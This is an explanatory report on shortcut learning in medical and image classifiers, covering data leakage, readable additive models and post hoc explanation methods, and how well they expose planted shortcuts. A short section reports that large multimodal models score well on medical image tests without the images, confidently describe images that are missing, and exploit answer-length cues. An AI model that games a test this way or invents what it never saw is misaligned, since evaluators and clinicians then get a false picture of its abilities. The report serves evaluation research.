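Developers who have few labelled images often start with a network that someone else trained on a large collection without diagnostic labels, for example by matching pictures to captions. This network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the developer trains a small classifier on those lists. A shortcut in the first network can affect every classifier built on it.

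Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on the network PubMedCLIP. The classifier scored 88.6 percent on the test set, with ill and healthy patients weighted equally. It classified every NIH image correctly, but in a more varied collection from publications and websites it wrongly flagged 40 percent of patients without COVID-19. PubMedCLIP had treated images of COVID-19 patients as similar because they had writing on them.

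In a second experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector of manufacturing defects. When they resized the photographs with a better method, which smooths out jagged edges, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. The detector had partly relied on fine pixel detail that had nothing to do with the defects, and the better method removed that detail.

### When the test itself is contaminated

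A held-out score can also misstate a model's accuracy on new cases from the same source. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 percent of new patients correctly, but 100 of its 200 test X-rays come from patients who were also in the training data. If it has memorised those patients, it gets all 100 of their X-rays right and 80 of the other 100, so it appears to be 90 percent accurate. This is called data leakage. Testing only on new patients from the same hospital would reveal it, but would not help with Model B.

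Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found 20 papers that documented errors in machine-learning research across 17 fields, affecting 329 studies. Leakage was among the errors in every field. Kapoor and Narayanan present the total as a lower bound, not the result of a systematic review, because fields use different terms for such errors. They define leakage broadly, as any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data, so the hospital tag would also count.

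Test contamination is especially likely with large language models because they train on text from the web, where many test questions are public. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs (2026)* cites evidence that models do better on public mathematics tests than on equivalent questions that researchers have kept private.

### Do current large models still take shortcuts?

The X-ray networks of 2018 to 2020 were small and specialised. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found that shortcuts were still common in models trained on far more varied data, even though such training might be expected to make models rely less on the quirks of a single dataset.

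*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about medical images from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 80.9 percent right with the images and 67.6 percent without them. The researchers then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7 percent right from the text alone, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing.

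Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on six tests when the images were missing. The models often described the missing images in confident detail. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it scored higher than the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent.

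These results show that a model could pass the tests by a shortcut, but not that it takes the shortcut when the image is there. A doctor who can guess a diagnosis from the case notes may still look at the scan. Changing the image gives better evidence. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. It followed the new image about half the time, so it was using the images, but not consistently. Some of the drop may have come from replacement images that were harder to read.

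In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead edited the answer options in 306 questions where the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. They removed this difference but kept the image, the question and the correct answer, and accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The difference had therefore been helping the models even when they had the image.

Training can produce this kind of reliance directly. *UniMod (2026)* describes a model fine-tuned on chest X-rays paired with text. The text was the easier predictor, so training could reduce the error without making the model's image component useful for diagnosis. The text component reached an AUC of 0.91, while the image component reached 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

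The leading models at the end of 2026 are newer than those tested here and may depend less on such cues. But a test that a model can pass without the images is still a poor measure of how well it uses them.

### Finding shortcuts by better testing

Researchers found most of these faults without reading a model's weights. Testing at a new hospital revealed the pneumonia network's fault, swapping markers revealed the COVID-19 networks' faults, and breaking down results by source revealed the 40 percent false-alarm rate. D'Amour and colleagues call such checks stress tests and distinguish three kinds, all of which need only the model's outputs: comparing subgroups, testing on data that differ in a known way, and changing one thing in an input to see whether the output changes.

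This is a strong objection to the idea that judging fit requires inspection. Stress tests also measure how much damage a shortcut does, which finding a suspicious feature inside a model does not. And an outside test can work even if nobody has guessed the cause, as Model B would fail at the third hospital whether or not anyone had thought about tags.

The usual objection to testing for shortcuts is that someone must first suspect the shortcut. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with 100 percent accuracy. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

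Testing a model at other hospitals can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, but only if the shortcut stops working there. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the tube instead. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model might do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning, one of the cues their networks used, differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data too, so some of the performance the networks kept on that data may have come from shortcuts.

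Subgroup tests have a similar gap because someone has to name the subgroups. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that, in some cases, training a model to protect its worst-off known group fails to help a group left off the list, or even harms it.

Software can help identify possible shortcuts. Gourabathina and colleagues look for patterns in the cases a model handles badly. On one set of hospital records, their method raised accuracy for the worst-off group by 6.1 percentage points without using group labels. But the method relies on the model's errors, and a shortcut that matches the diagnosis perfectly in the available data may produce hardly any. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" (2025)* proposes training a text-only model on a test's questions to find those that can be answered without the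 image. This can reveal patterns in the wording that no one has noticed, but the designer must first decide to check the text.

Careful design does not always remove the patterns either. *NeuroQA (2026)*, a test on brain scans, balanced the answers and removed question templates that revealed too much about the answer. It is still possible to score 49.4 percent without seeing a scan, compared with 39.5 percent by chance. Clinicians who took a sample of 100 questions averaged 48.9 percent.

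So the reply refutes the claim that testing will find every shortcut, but it doesn't show that inspection would find the ones testing misses. Researchers could read the asthma rule, so they found it without having suspected it, but the network that Zech and colleagues trained had 6,963,081 parameters and no rules to read.

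## Models simple enough to read

The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s noticed the asthma pattern because one of their programs produced its results as if-then rules. A developer can aim for a readable model from the start by training only models in which a person can follow how each input affects the output. People often expect such models to be less accurate. Additive models are the best-known attempt to combine readability with accuracy, and a well-known test of them used the same pneumonia data.

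### One curve per input

A generalized additive model works out a separate contribution from each input and adds the contributions up. The version with pairwise interactions has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected output, which here is the probability that a patient dies. β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a map showing the extra effect of two inputs together. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes, g is usually the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to the total multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

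A reviewer reads the model by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis of a curve and looking up the curve's height. In Caruana and colleagues' 2015 model, the age curve stays at −0.27 until about 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds about one point. Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk, and all other contributions are zero. An 86-year-old with that fever then scores −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of 30 percent. A 40-year-old with the same fever scores −1.47, or 19 percent.

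The model used the first pneumonia dataset, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The training algorithm fitted a curve for each input, ranked all possible pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they explained, and kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms. On the test patients, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees. Its lead over logistic regression was only slightly smaller than the 1990s neural network's.

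Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs. Their additive model tied with boosted trees, an opaque method, at an AUC of about 0.78, but it had 4,456 terms. Reading them at one a minute would take 74 hours, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a single patient's prediction, and found that usually fewer than 100 mattered. As with the 10,000-leaf decision tree, a person can follow one prediction but not take in the whole model.

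### What the pneumonia curves revealed

In the new model, as in the earlier ones, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. So did chest pain and chronic lung disease, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with these conditions, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

The heart-rate curve showed high risk at very slow and very fast rates, but no differences in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The dataset used zero for any rate that was normal or unmeasured, which covered 91 percent of patients. If a hospital entered a real rate of 72, the model would therefore use a part of the curve that was not based on any patient's data. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal this problem, because their rates were coded the same way.

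In the blood urea data, a value of zero meant that nobody had measured it. The model also assigned lower risk to these patients, probably because doctors skip the test for patients who seem healthy. If a hospital began testing everyone, the model could no longer use missing tests to predict risk.

### Repairing a curve

Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a reviewer can delete one without raising or lowering predictions overall. The reviewer could also redraw the asthma curve so that it raises the predicted risk. Deleting a curve after training leaves the others unchanged, whereas retraining without the asthma variable would shift more of the pattern onto the wheezing curve.

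In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe a tool for making such edits by dragging parts of a curve. They and a physician used it on the same pneumonia model, setting the effect of asthma to zero and smoothing a sudden rise in risk between the ages of 86 and 87. They also raised the curve for patients over 100, whom the model had treated as no more at risk than people 30 years younger.

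That last edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. But it affected just 28 patients in the sample, and it turned two correct predictions for them into false alarms. The affected patients were disproportionately women, who tend to live longer. Errors in a small group barely change the overall score, so the tool also reports accuracy for the affected patients alone.

Experts can also disagree about whether a curve needs repair. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model that gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt. Five thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought people should not be penalized for having no debt.

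### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants readable models to be the default for decisions with serious consequences. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

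One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate. The form's length also makes errors likely. If clerks mistype 1 percent of 130 entries, 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. But COMPAS is a weak example of a model too large to read, since Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it.

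Rudin's more general argument starts from the *Rashomon set*, which is all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), noise makes complex models more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, so analysts choose from a simpler class of models. A larger share of that class then performs about equally well.

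D'Amour and colleagues treated the existence of many equally accurate models as a danger because the models may behave differently in use, while Rudin sees it as a chance to pick a better one. Both can be right, but to take that chance a developer has to find a readable model. The algorithm that produced the three arrest rules minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if that cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The algorithm took less than a minute on the Florida data, but problems of this kind are computationally hard in general.

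Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would make organisations report how well readable methods do on the same task.

### Does readability cost accuracy on tables?

An additive model with pairwise terms cannot represent some patterns. Suppose three switches are each on half the time, independently, and an alarm sounds when an odd number of them are on. Knowing the position of one or two switches does not help predict the alarm, so every curve and pairwise map is flat. The model does no better than chance, although a three-line program could predict the alarm perfectly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) expects additive models to do worse when high-order interactions dominate, but describes them as competitive on tabular data, particularly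 small datasets.

Recent comparisons do not settle how often this matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real tables. Additive models were among the best at predicting quantities, while no method was consistently best at yes-or-no questions. But the study compared readable methods only with each other. It cites earlier work on additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between readable and opaque models.

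An October 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which compares 41 methods on 142 tables, is less encouraging. The leading method, a neural network pretrained on many other tables, won 83 percent of its match-ups, while the best linear model won 25 percent. Rudin could fairly reply that linear models are too simple to represent readable models in general, and none of the 41 methods was an additive model. But random forests, which the 2015 pneumonia model beat, won only 30 percent at best. Matching the opaque methods of 2015 is therefore no longer good evidence that readable models can perform as well as opaque ones.

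### Images and named concepts

Rudin's argument from noise does not apply to photographs, because "chair" is always a right label for a picture that contains a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate such tasks. Additive models are also less appealing for images. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,176 curves, and a reviewer could learn nothing about chairs from the curve for the pixel in row 40, column 60.

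Rudin suggests classifying images with a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. It might identify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those in training pictures of that species. Early versions were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

Another approach is the concept bottleneck model, which works in two stages. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) gives the example of a network that scores an image for concepts such as whiskers and a tail, then uses those scores to predict "cat". A person can inspect the scores and correct any that are wrong. However, the second stage cannot use anything the concepts leave out, and according to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this often lowers accuracy. Some developers recover the lost accuracy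 by adding a side channel of unnamed signals, but then the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction.

*AnyBottle* (2026) reports a concept model whose accuracy matched, beat or came within two percentage points of an opaque model's on six image datasets. But high accuracy does not show that the model uses the concepts as named.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) checked this on the field's standard test, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph, and the best was 37.5 percent accurate at identifying species. Two standard concept models, working from the photographs, reached 73 and 77 percent. The human labels are noisy, so 37.5 percent is not a strict limit on the accuracy possible from the concepts alone, but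 the gap is large.

Part of the gap arose because developers usually give every training photograph of a species the same concept labels, even if the bird's tail is out of view. A network can therefore recognise the species first and infer "curved beak" from that, without using the beak. But the two models still reached 58 and 68 percent when they learned from labels made separately for each photograph. Most of the species information in the concept scores came from parts of the picture outside the feature itself. When Saralajew and colleagues limited each score to evidence from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy obtainable from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Even then, scores for body features peaked near the body only 18 percent of the time and mostly came from the head, which is very distinctive of the species.

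The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to. In the 77-percent model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases. A reviewer who read the scores would have missed what the prediction depended on. Similarly, correcting a concept can fail because the second stage may have learned to treat "curved beak" as a code for a species. On one dataset in *Chat-CBM* (2025), standard concept models were highly accurate, but correcting their concepts did not help.

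Rudin writes that a readable model would have exposed the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in X-rays. The bird results make that doubtful for concept models, because a concept with a sensible name can still rely on a shortcut.

### Text

A single word means more than a single pixel, but its effect depends heavily on context, so developers use concepts in language models too. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) added a concept layer to GPT-2, an early language model. On four text-classification datasets, the best version scored within two percentage points of an ordinary GPT-2 fine-tuned for the same task.

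Generating text is harder, because the concepts have to cover almost anything. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs announced a language model that can trace each piece of its output to named concepts. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a library of more than 33,000 such concepts. In experiments spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer reduced accuracy slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The finished model's average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

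This is good evidence that a model can include a concept layer without losing much accuracy. But the layer makes only part of the model readable, since it holds 4 percent of the parameters and has a channel for concepts that nobody has named. A reviewer might learn that "tax law" contributed to a word, but the network that detected tax law is as opaque as any other.

### When a readable curve misleads

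Even when every input has a plain meaning, a curve shows an association, not a cause. In the 2015 pneumonia model, risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may come from changes in activity or health insurance at retirement. The second might be an artefact, or doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. If so, the jump should shrink once older patients get the same care as younger ones, but the curve alone doesn't show whether treatment is the cause.

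Correlated inputs cause a further problem because formulas with different weights can make the same predictions. Suppose a hospital records the same measurement in two columns, x₁ and x₂, that always agree. The formulas x₁, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ then give identical predictions, but the last makes a high x₂ look protective. If the columns later disagree, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the three formulas give 1, ½ and 2.

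Inputs do not have to be identical for this to happen. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, created artificial data in which three inputs directly affected the outcome. They then replaced one of the three with a closely related input. The typical prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone who saw only the model trained with the replacement would find a clear curve for an input with no direct effect, and little in the model's accuracy to suggest a problem.

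When many models are good, a readable one is likely to exist, but it is also risky to trust any single model's explanation of the data. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several equally good models to compare. For the pneumonia data, comparing ten models of 56 terms each would mean reading 560 graphs.

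## Explaining an opaque model after training

When developers cannot replace an opaque model with a readable one, they can run a separate method on the finished model to produce a post hoc explanation of its behaviour. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere. It could still help a reviewer if it is right about what the reviewer needs to know, such as whether a network relies on a hospital tag.

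Four kinds of method are widely used: approximating the model near one case, dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, testing the model for a named concept, and ranking the training examples by influence.

### A simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME explains one prediction at a time and needs only the model's outputs. For an image, it cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, makes variants with some patches greyed out, runs the model on each variant, and fits a simple formula to the results. For text, it removes words instead.

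Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90 percent probability of showing a wolf. The probability falls to 20 percent with the snow greyed out, to 80 percent with the animal greyed out, and to 10 percent with both greyed out. This formula, in which each name stands for 1 if that part is visible and 0 if it is grey, reproduces all four results:

0.1 + 0.1 × animal + 0.7 × snow

Suppose an image classifier gives the snow in a photo seven times as much weight as the animal. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show the same fault in an actual classifier, which identified wolves by the snow in the background.

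Real pictures have more patches, and a simple formula rarely matches the model exactly. LIME picks the formula *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where L = Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *f* is the model, *z* is a variant of the picture, and *z*′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which patches the variant keeps. L is a sum of squared differences between the formula and the model, weighted by π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the variant's distance from the original picture and σ is a width that the user sets. More distant variants count for less. A variant at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has a weight of 0.02. The term Ω(*g*) penalises complicated formulas. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most ten patches.

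The formula describes the model's behaviour near one picture and may be wrong for others. It can fail even near that picture if the model's output is highly nonlinear there. Patches may also be the wrong features for explaining the model. For example, greying them out cannot explain a model that calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned.

LIME exposed a flaw in a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent held-out accuracy. For one post, LIME's explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those posts were in the atheism class. Deleting the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters. A reviewer who sees "Posting" at the top of the explanation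 can tell that something is wrong without having suspected it beforehand.

### Dividing credit among inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a model, an input's Shapley value is the change in the output when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Suppose a model estimates the probability of pneumonia from a hospital tag and a shadow on the lung. It estimates 10 percent given neither, 50 percent given only the tag, 30 percent given only the shadow, and 90 percent given both.

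- If the tag comes first, it adds 40 points and the shadow then adds 40.
- If the shadow comes first, it adds 20 points and the tag then adds 60.

The tag's Shapley value is 50 points, the average of 40 and 60, and the shadow's is 30, the average of 40 and 20. Together they account for the whole rise from 10 to 90 percent. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The 46 inputs in the first pneumonia dataset can be known or unknown in about 70 trillion combinations. SHAP, the best-known software for calculating Shapley values, therefore usually estimates them.

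A model normally needs all its inputs, so someone has to decide how to fill in the tag when it is treated as unknown. Suppose a model uses only the tag, and predicts 90 percent with it and 10 percent without it. Half the patients have a tag, and exactly those patients have a shadow. If we draw the missing tag at random from all patients, then for a patient with both, the tag gets 40 percentage points of credit and the shadow gets none. If we draw it only from patients who match on the shadow, each gets 20 points, because knowing the shadow reveals the tag. Both calculations follow the Shapley rule, but the second could persuade a reviewer that the model uses the lungs when it uses only the tag.

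Image heatmaps divide credit for a model's score among the pixels. Many use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter.

### Testing for a named concept

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures whether a network's output depends on a concept the reviewer has chosen. To test for hospital tags, the reviewer collects images with and without tags and records the activity they produce in one layer of the network. The reviewer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the activity from tagged images.

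The last step is to check whether moving the activity along that vector raises the score for a diagnosis. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the score rises by 2 for each unit of activity in the first neuron and by 1 for each unit in the second. The score then rises by 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for each unit moved along the vector.

Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the example images usually need to come from a single class. Otherwise, if most of the tagged images show ill patients, the vector will mix the tag with the illness. The reviewer also has to think of the concept, a step that newer tools such as sparse autoencoders try to avoid.

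### Ranking training examples

Another way to explain a prediction is to find the training examples that most affected it. The rent model, fitted to three flats, predicted 1,219 euros for a fourth. Retraining it without the smallest flat changes the prediction to 1,223 euros, without the middle one to 1,200, and without the largest to 1,238, so the smallest flat had the least influence.

Retraining a large network once for every training example would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the effect of giving training example *i* slightly more weight on the error for a test case *t*:

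influence = −∇ℓ(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*i*)

The gradients ∇ℓ give how the error on each case changes with each parameter, and *H* describes how the training error curves around the trained parameters. A training example has a large influence if fitting it better would shift the parameters in a way that substantially changes the error on the test case. If the training examples ranked most influential for an X-ray with a hospital tag are mostly tagged too, the network may be using the tag.

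### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually drives the model's output, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to the reader. An explanation can have either property without the other. The invented Model B, for example, diagnoses lung disease entirely from a hospital tag. A heatmap that highlighted the lungs would be plausible but unfaithful. One that highlighted the tag would be faithful but implausible, and would alert a doctor because it makes no medical sense.

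A reviewer can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it, but judging whether it is faithful requires some independent knowledge of how the model works, which the reviewer usually lacks. Researchers can get some of this knowledge by training models with shortcuts they planted themselves.

### What explanations revealed about planted shortcuts

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, a tag reading "MGH" marked the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

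The researchers confirmed that a network used a shortcut by computing its spurious score, the fraction of images that the network moved into the marked class when they added the signal. They used only images that lacked the signal and that the network had not already assigned to that class. If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays moves 90 of them, the score is 0.9. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as sound only if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

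They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network in three ways.

- For known signals, they compared a shortcut network's heatmap of an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal. High similarity is good.
- For unknown signals, they compared heatmaps from shortcut and sound networks on images without the signal. High similarity is bad, because nothing would warn a reviewer who had only ordinary images.
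- For false alarms, they compared heatmaps from shortcut and sound networks on images with the signal. High similarity is again bad, because a sound network would look as if it used the shortcut.

As a rule of thumb, the researchers consider a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. The table gives the range across four gradient-based methods for the hand X-rays.

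| Measure | Good result | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted tags and stripes that were in the image but missed the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for networks that ignored it. For the dog photographs, heatmaps from sound networks had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 with a picture highlighting only the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

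The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a reviewer who had only untagged images would not discover a tag from the heatmaps. Yet for three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, so the heatmaps from shortcut and sound networks did differ. This difference hardly helps a reviewer who has one network and does not know what a sound network's heatmap should look like.

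When the researchers tested for each shortcut by name, concept tests detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between shortcut and sound networks. They also tried software that cuts up images to propose concepts automatically, but it isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

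Influence rankings had a similar limitation. When the test image was tagged, a shortcut network's rankings contained more tagged training images, but the reviewer had to choose a tagged image and notice the pattern. The shortcut networks' rankings also did *better* on a standard check, which counts how many top-ranked examples belong to the right class.

### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

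| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the shortcut model. Heatmaps and concept tests helped somewhat even without a warning. People who saw either gave the shortcut model a 3 and the sound one a 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. But a 3 is neutral and would not necessarily stop anyone from using the model. About half the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might have done better.

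The tools could confirm some visible shortcuts that the reviewer already suspected, but they failed on unknown ones. This is a serious limitation because a reviewer who suspects a tag can more simply run a stress test, adding the tag to some images and counting how often the answer changes, as the researchers did to compute the spurious score.

The results may not apply to every explanation method, since Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or Shapley values. They also tested only image models. Shortcuts may be easier to spot in text, because an explanation can list a word that the model uses as a shortcut, as it did with "Posting".

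### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion about unknown shortcuts, arguing that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, and a perfect heatmap scored 1.

Researchers replaced the human reviewer with a trained detector. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 networks that used the signal as a shortcut and 100 that did not, all on simple pictures of shapes. The detector learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then classified explanations of the remaining 60. It was right 72 to 100 percent of the time with heatmaps, 68 to 89 percent with influence rankings, and 57 to 74 percent with a concept method, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

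On one of the two image sets, the heatmap detector was at least 98 percent accurate even on images that lacked the signal and came from unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the heatmaps for those images that a person could use. The heatmaps therefore contained information about shortcuts that human reviewers would miss.

This result counts against the claim that explanations contain no trace of a shortcut when the signal is absent. It is less helpful to a reviewer facing an unknown shortcut, because the detector was trained on 70 networks with the same planted signal, and somebody had to know the shortcut to make them. The experiment did not test whether the detector could recognise kinds of shortcut absent from its training, which would make it much more useful.

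### How much a flag should change a reviewer's mind

A tool that is right more often than chance may still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 20 percent of models use a shortcut, and a tool flags 60 percent of those and 30 percent of sound models. Out of 1,000 models, it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a shortcut | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 240 | 560 | 800 |
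| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Of the 640 models with a clean result, 80 use a shortcut, so a clean result lowers the chance of a shortcut only from 20 to 12.5 percent. A flag raises it to 33 percent (120 out of 360), so two-thirds of flagged models do not use one.

These rates are invented, and the chances would differ with a better tool. Cardozo and colleagues achieved 98.7 percent accuracy with heatmaps for one signal. If a detector were that accurate on both kinds of model, a clean result would lower the chance to 0.3 percent and a flag would raise it to 95 percent. If a tool flagged both kinds equally often, the reviewer would learn nothing from its result.

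The weaker tool could still save work. A team that directly tested only the 360 flagged models would check 60 percent of the shortcut models for 36 percent of the effort. It would miss the other 80 shortcut models, so the tool can help a team decide which models to test first but doesn't justify approving the unflagged models.

### Finding and fixing shortcuts in 2026

Delzer and Bender studied whether explanation methods help repair image classifiers when data are scarce. In one experiment, a colour difference between two hospitals matched the presence of cancer in 98 percent of tissue images. The classifier scored 99.0 percent on validation images with the same pattern, but only 55.3 percent on balanced test images.

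SpRAy is a method for finding such shortcuts. It sorts the heatmaps for a whole dataset into clusters of similar ones, so a reviewer can examine a few clusters instead of thousands of heatmaps. It worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures in which the shortcut was the brightness of the background. On one set of portraits, where the opacity of a watermark was correlated with smiling, only 20 percent of the images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there. On portraits where hair colour was correlated with gender, it gave no usable groups.

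Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters by hand. They knew what the shortcut was, and doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results. But SpRAy also grouped some tissue images by a black bar that appeared only in healthy samples, and some portraits by background colour. Nobody had planted these patterns, and although they interfered with the experiment, they would have been useful to a reviewer looking for unknown shortcuts, who could then have tested whether the classifier used them.

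Of the five repair methods in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) did best most often. It alters an image slightly until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. In one portrait, CFKD made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged, yet the classifier switched to "smiling". CFKD adds such images to the training data with the correct label. The teacher only has to see that the person is still not smiling, and can do so without suspecting the watermark.

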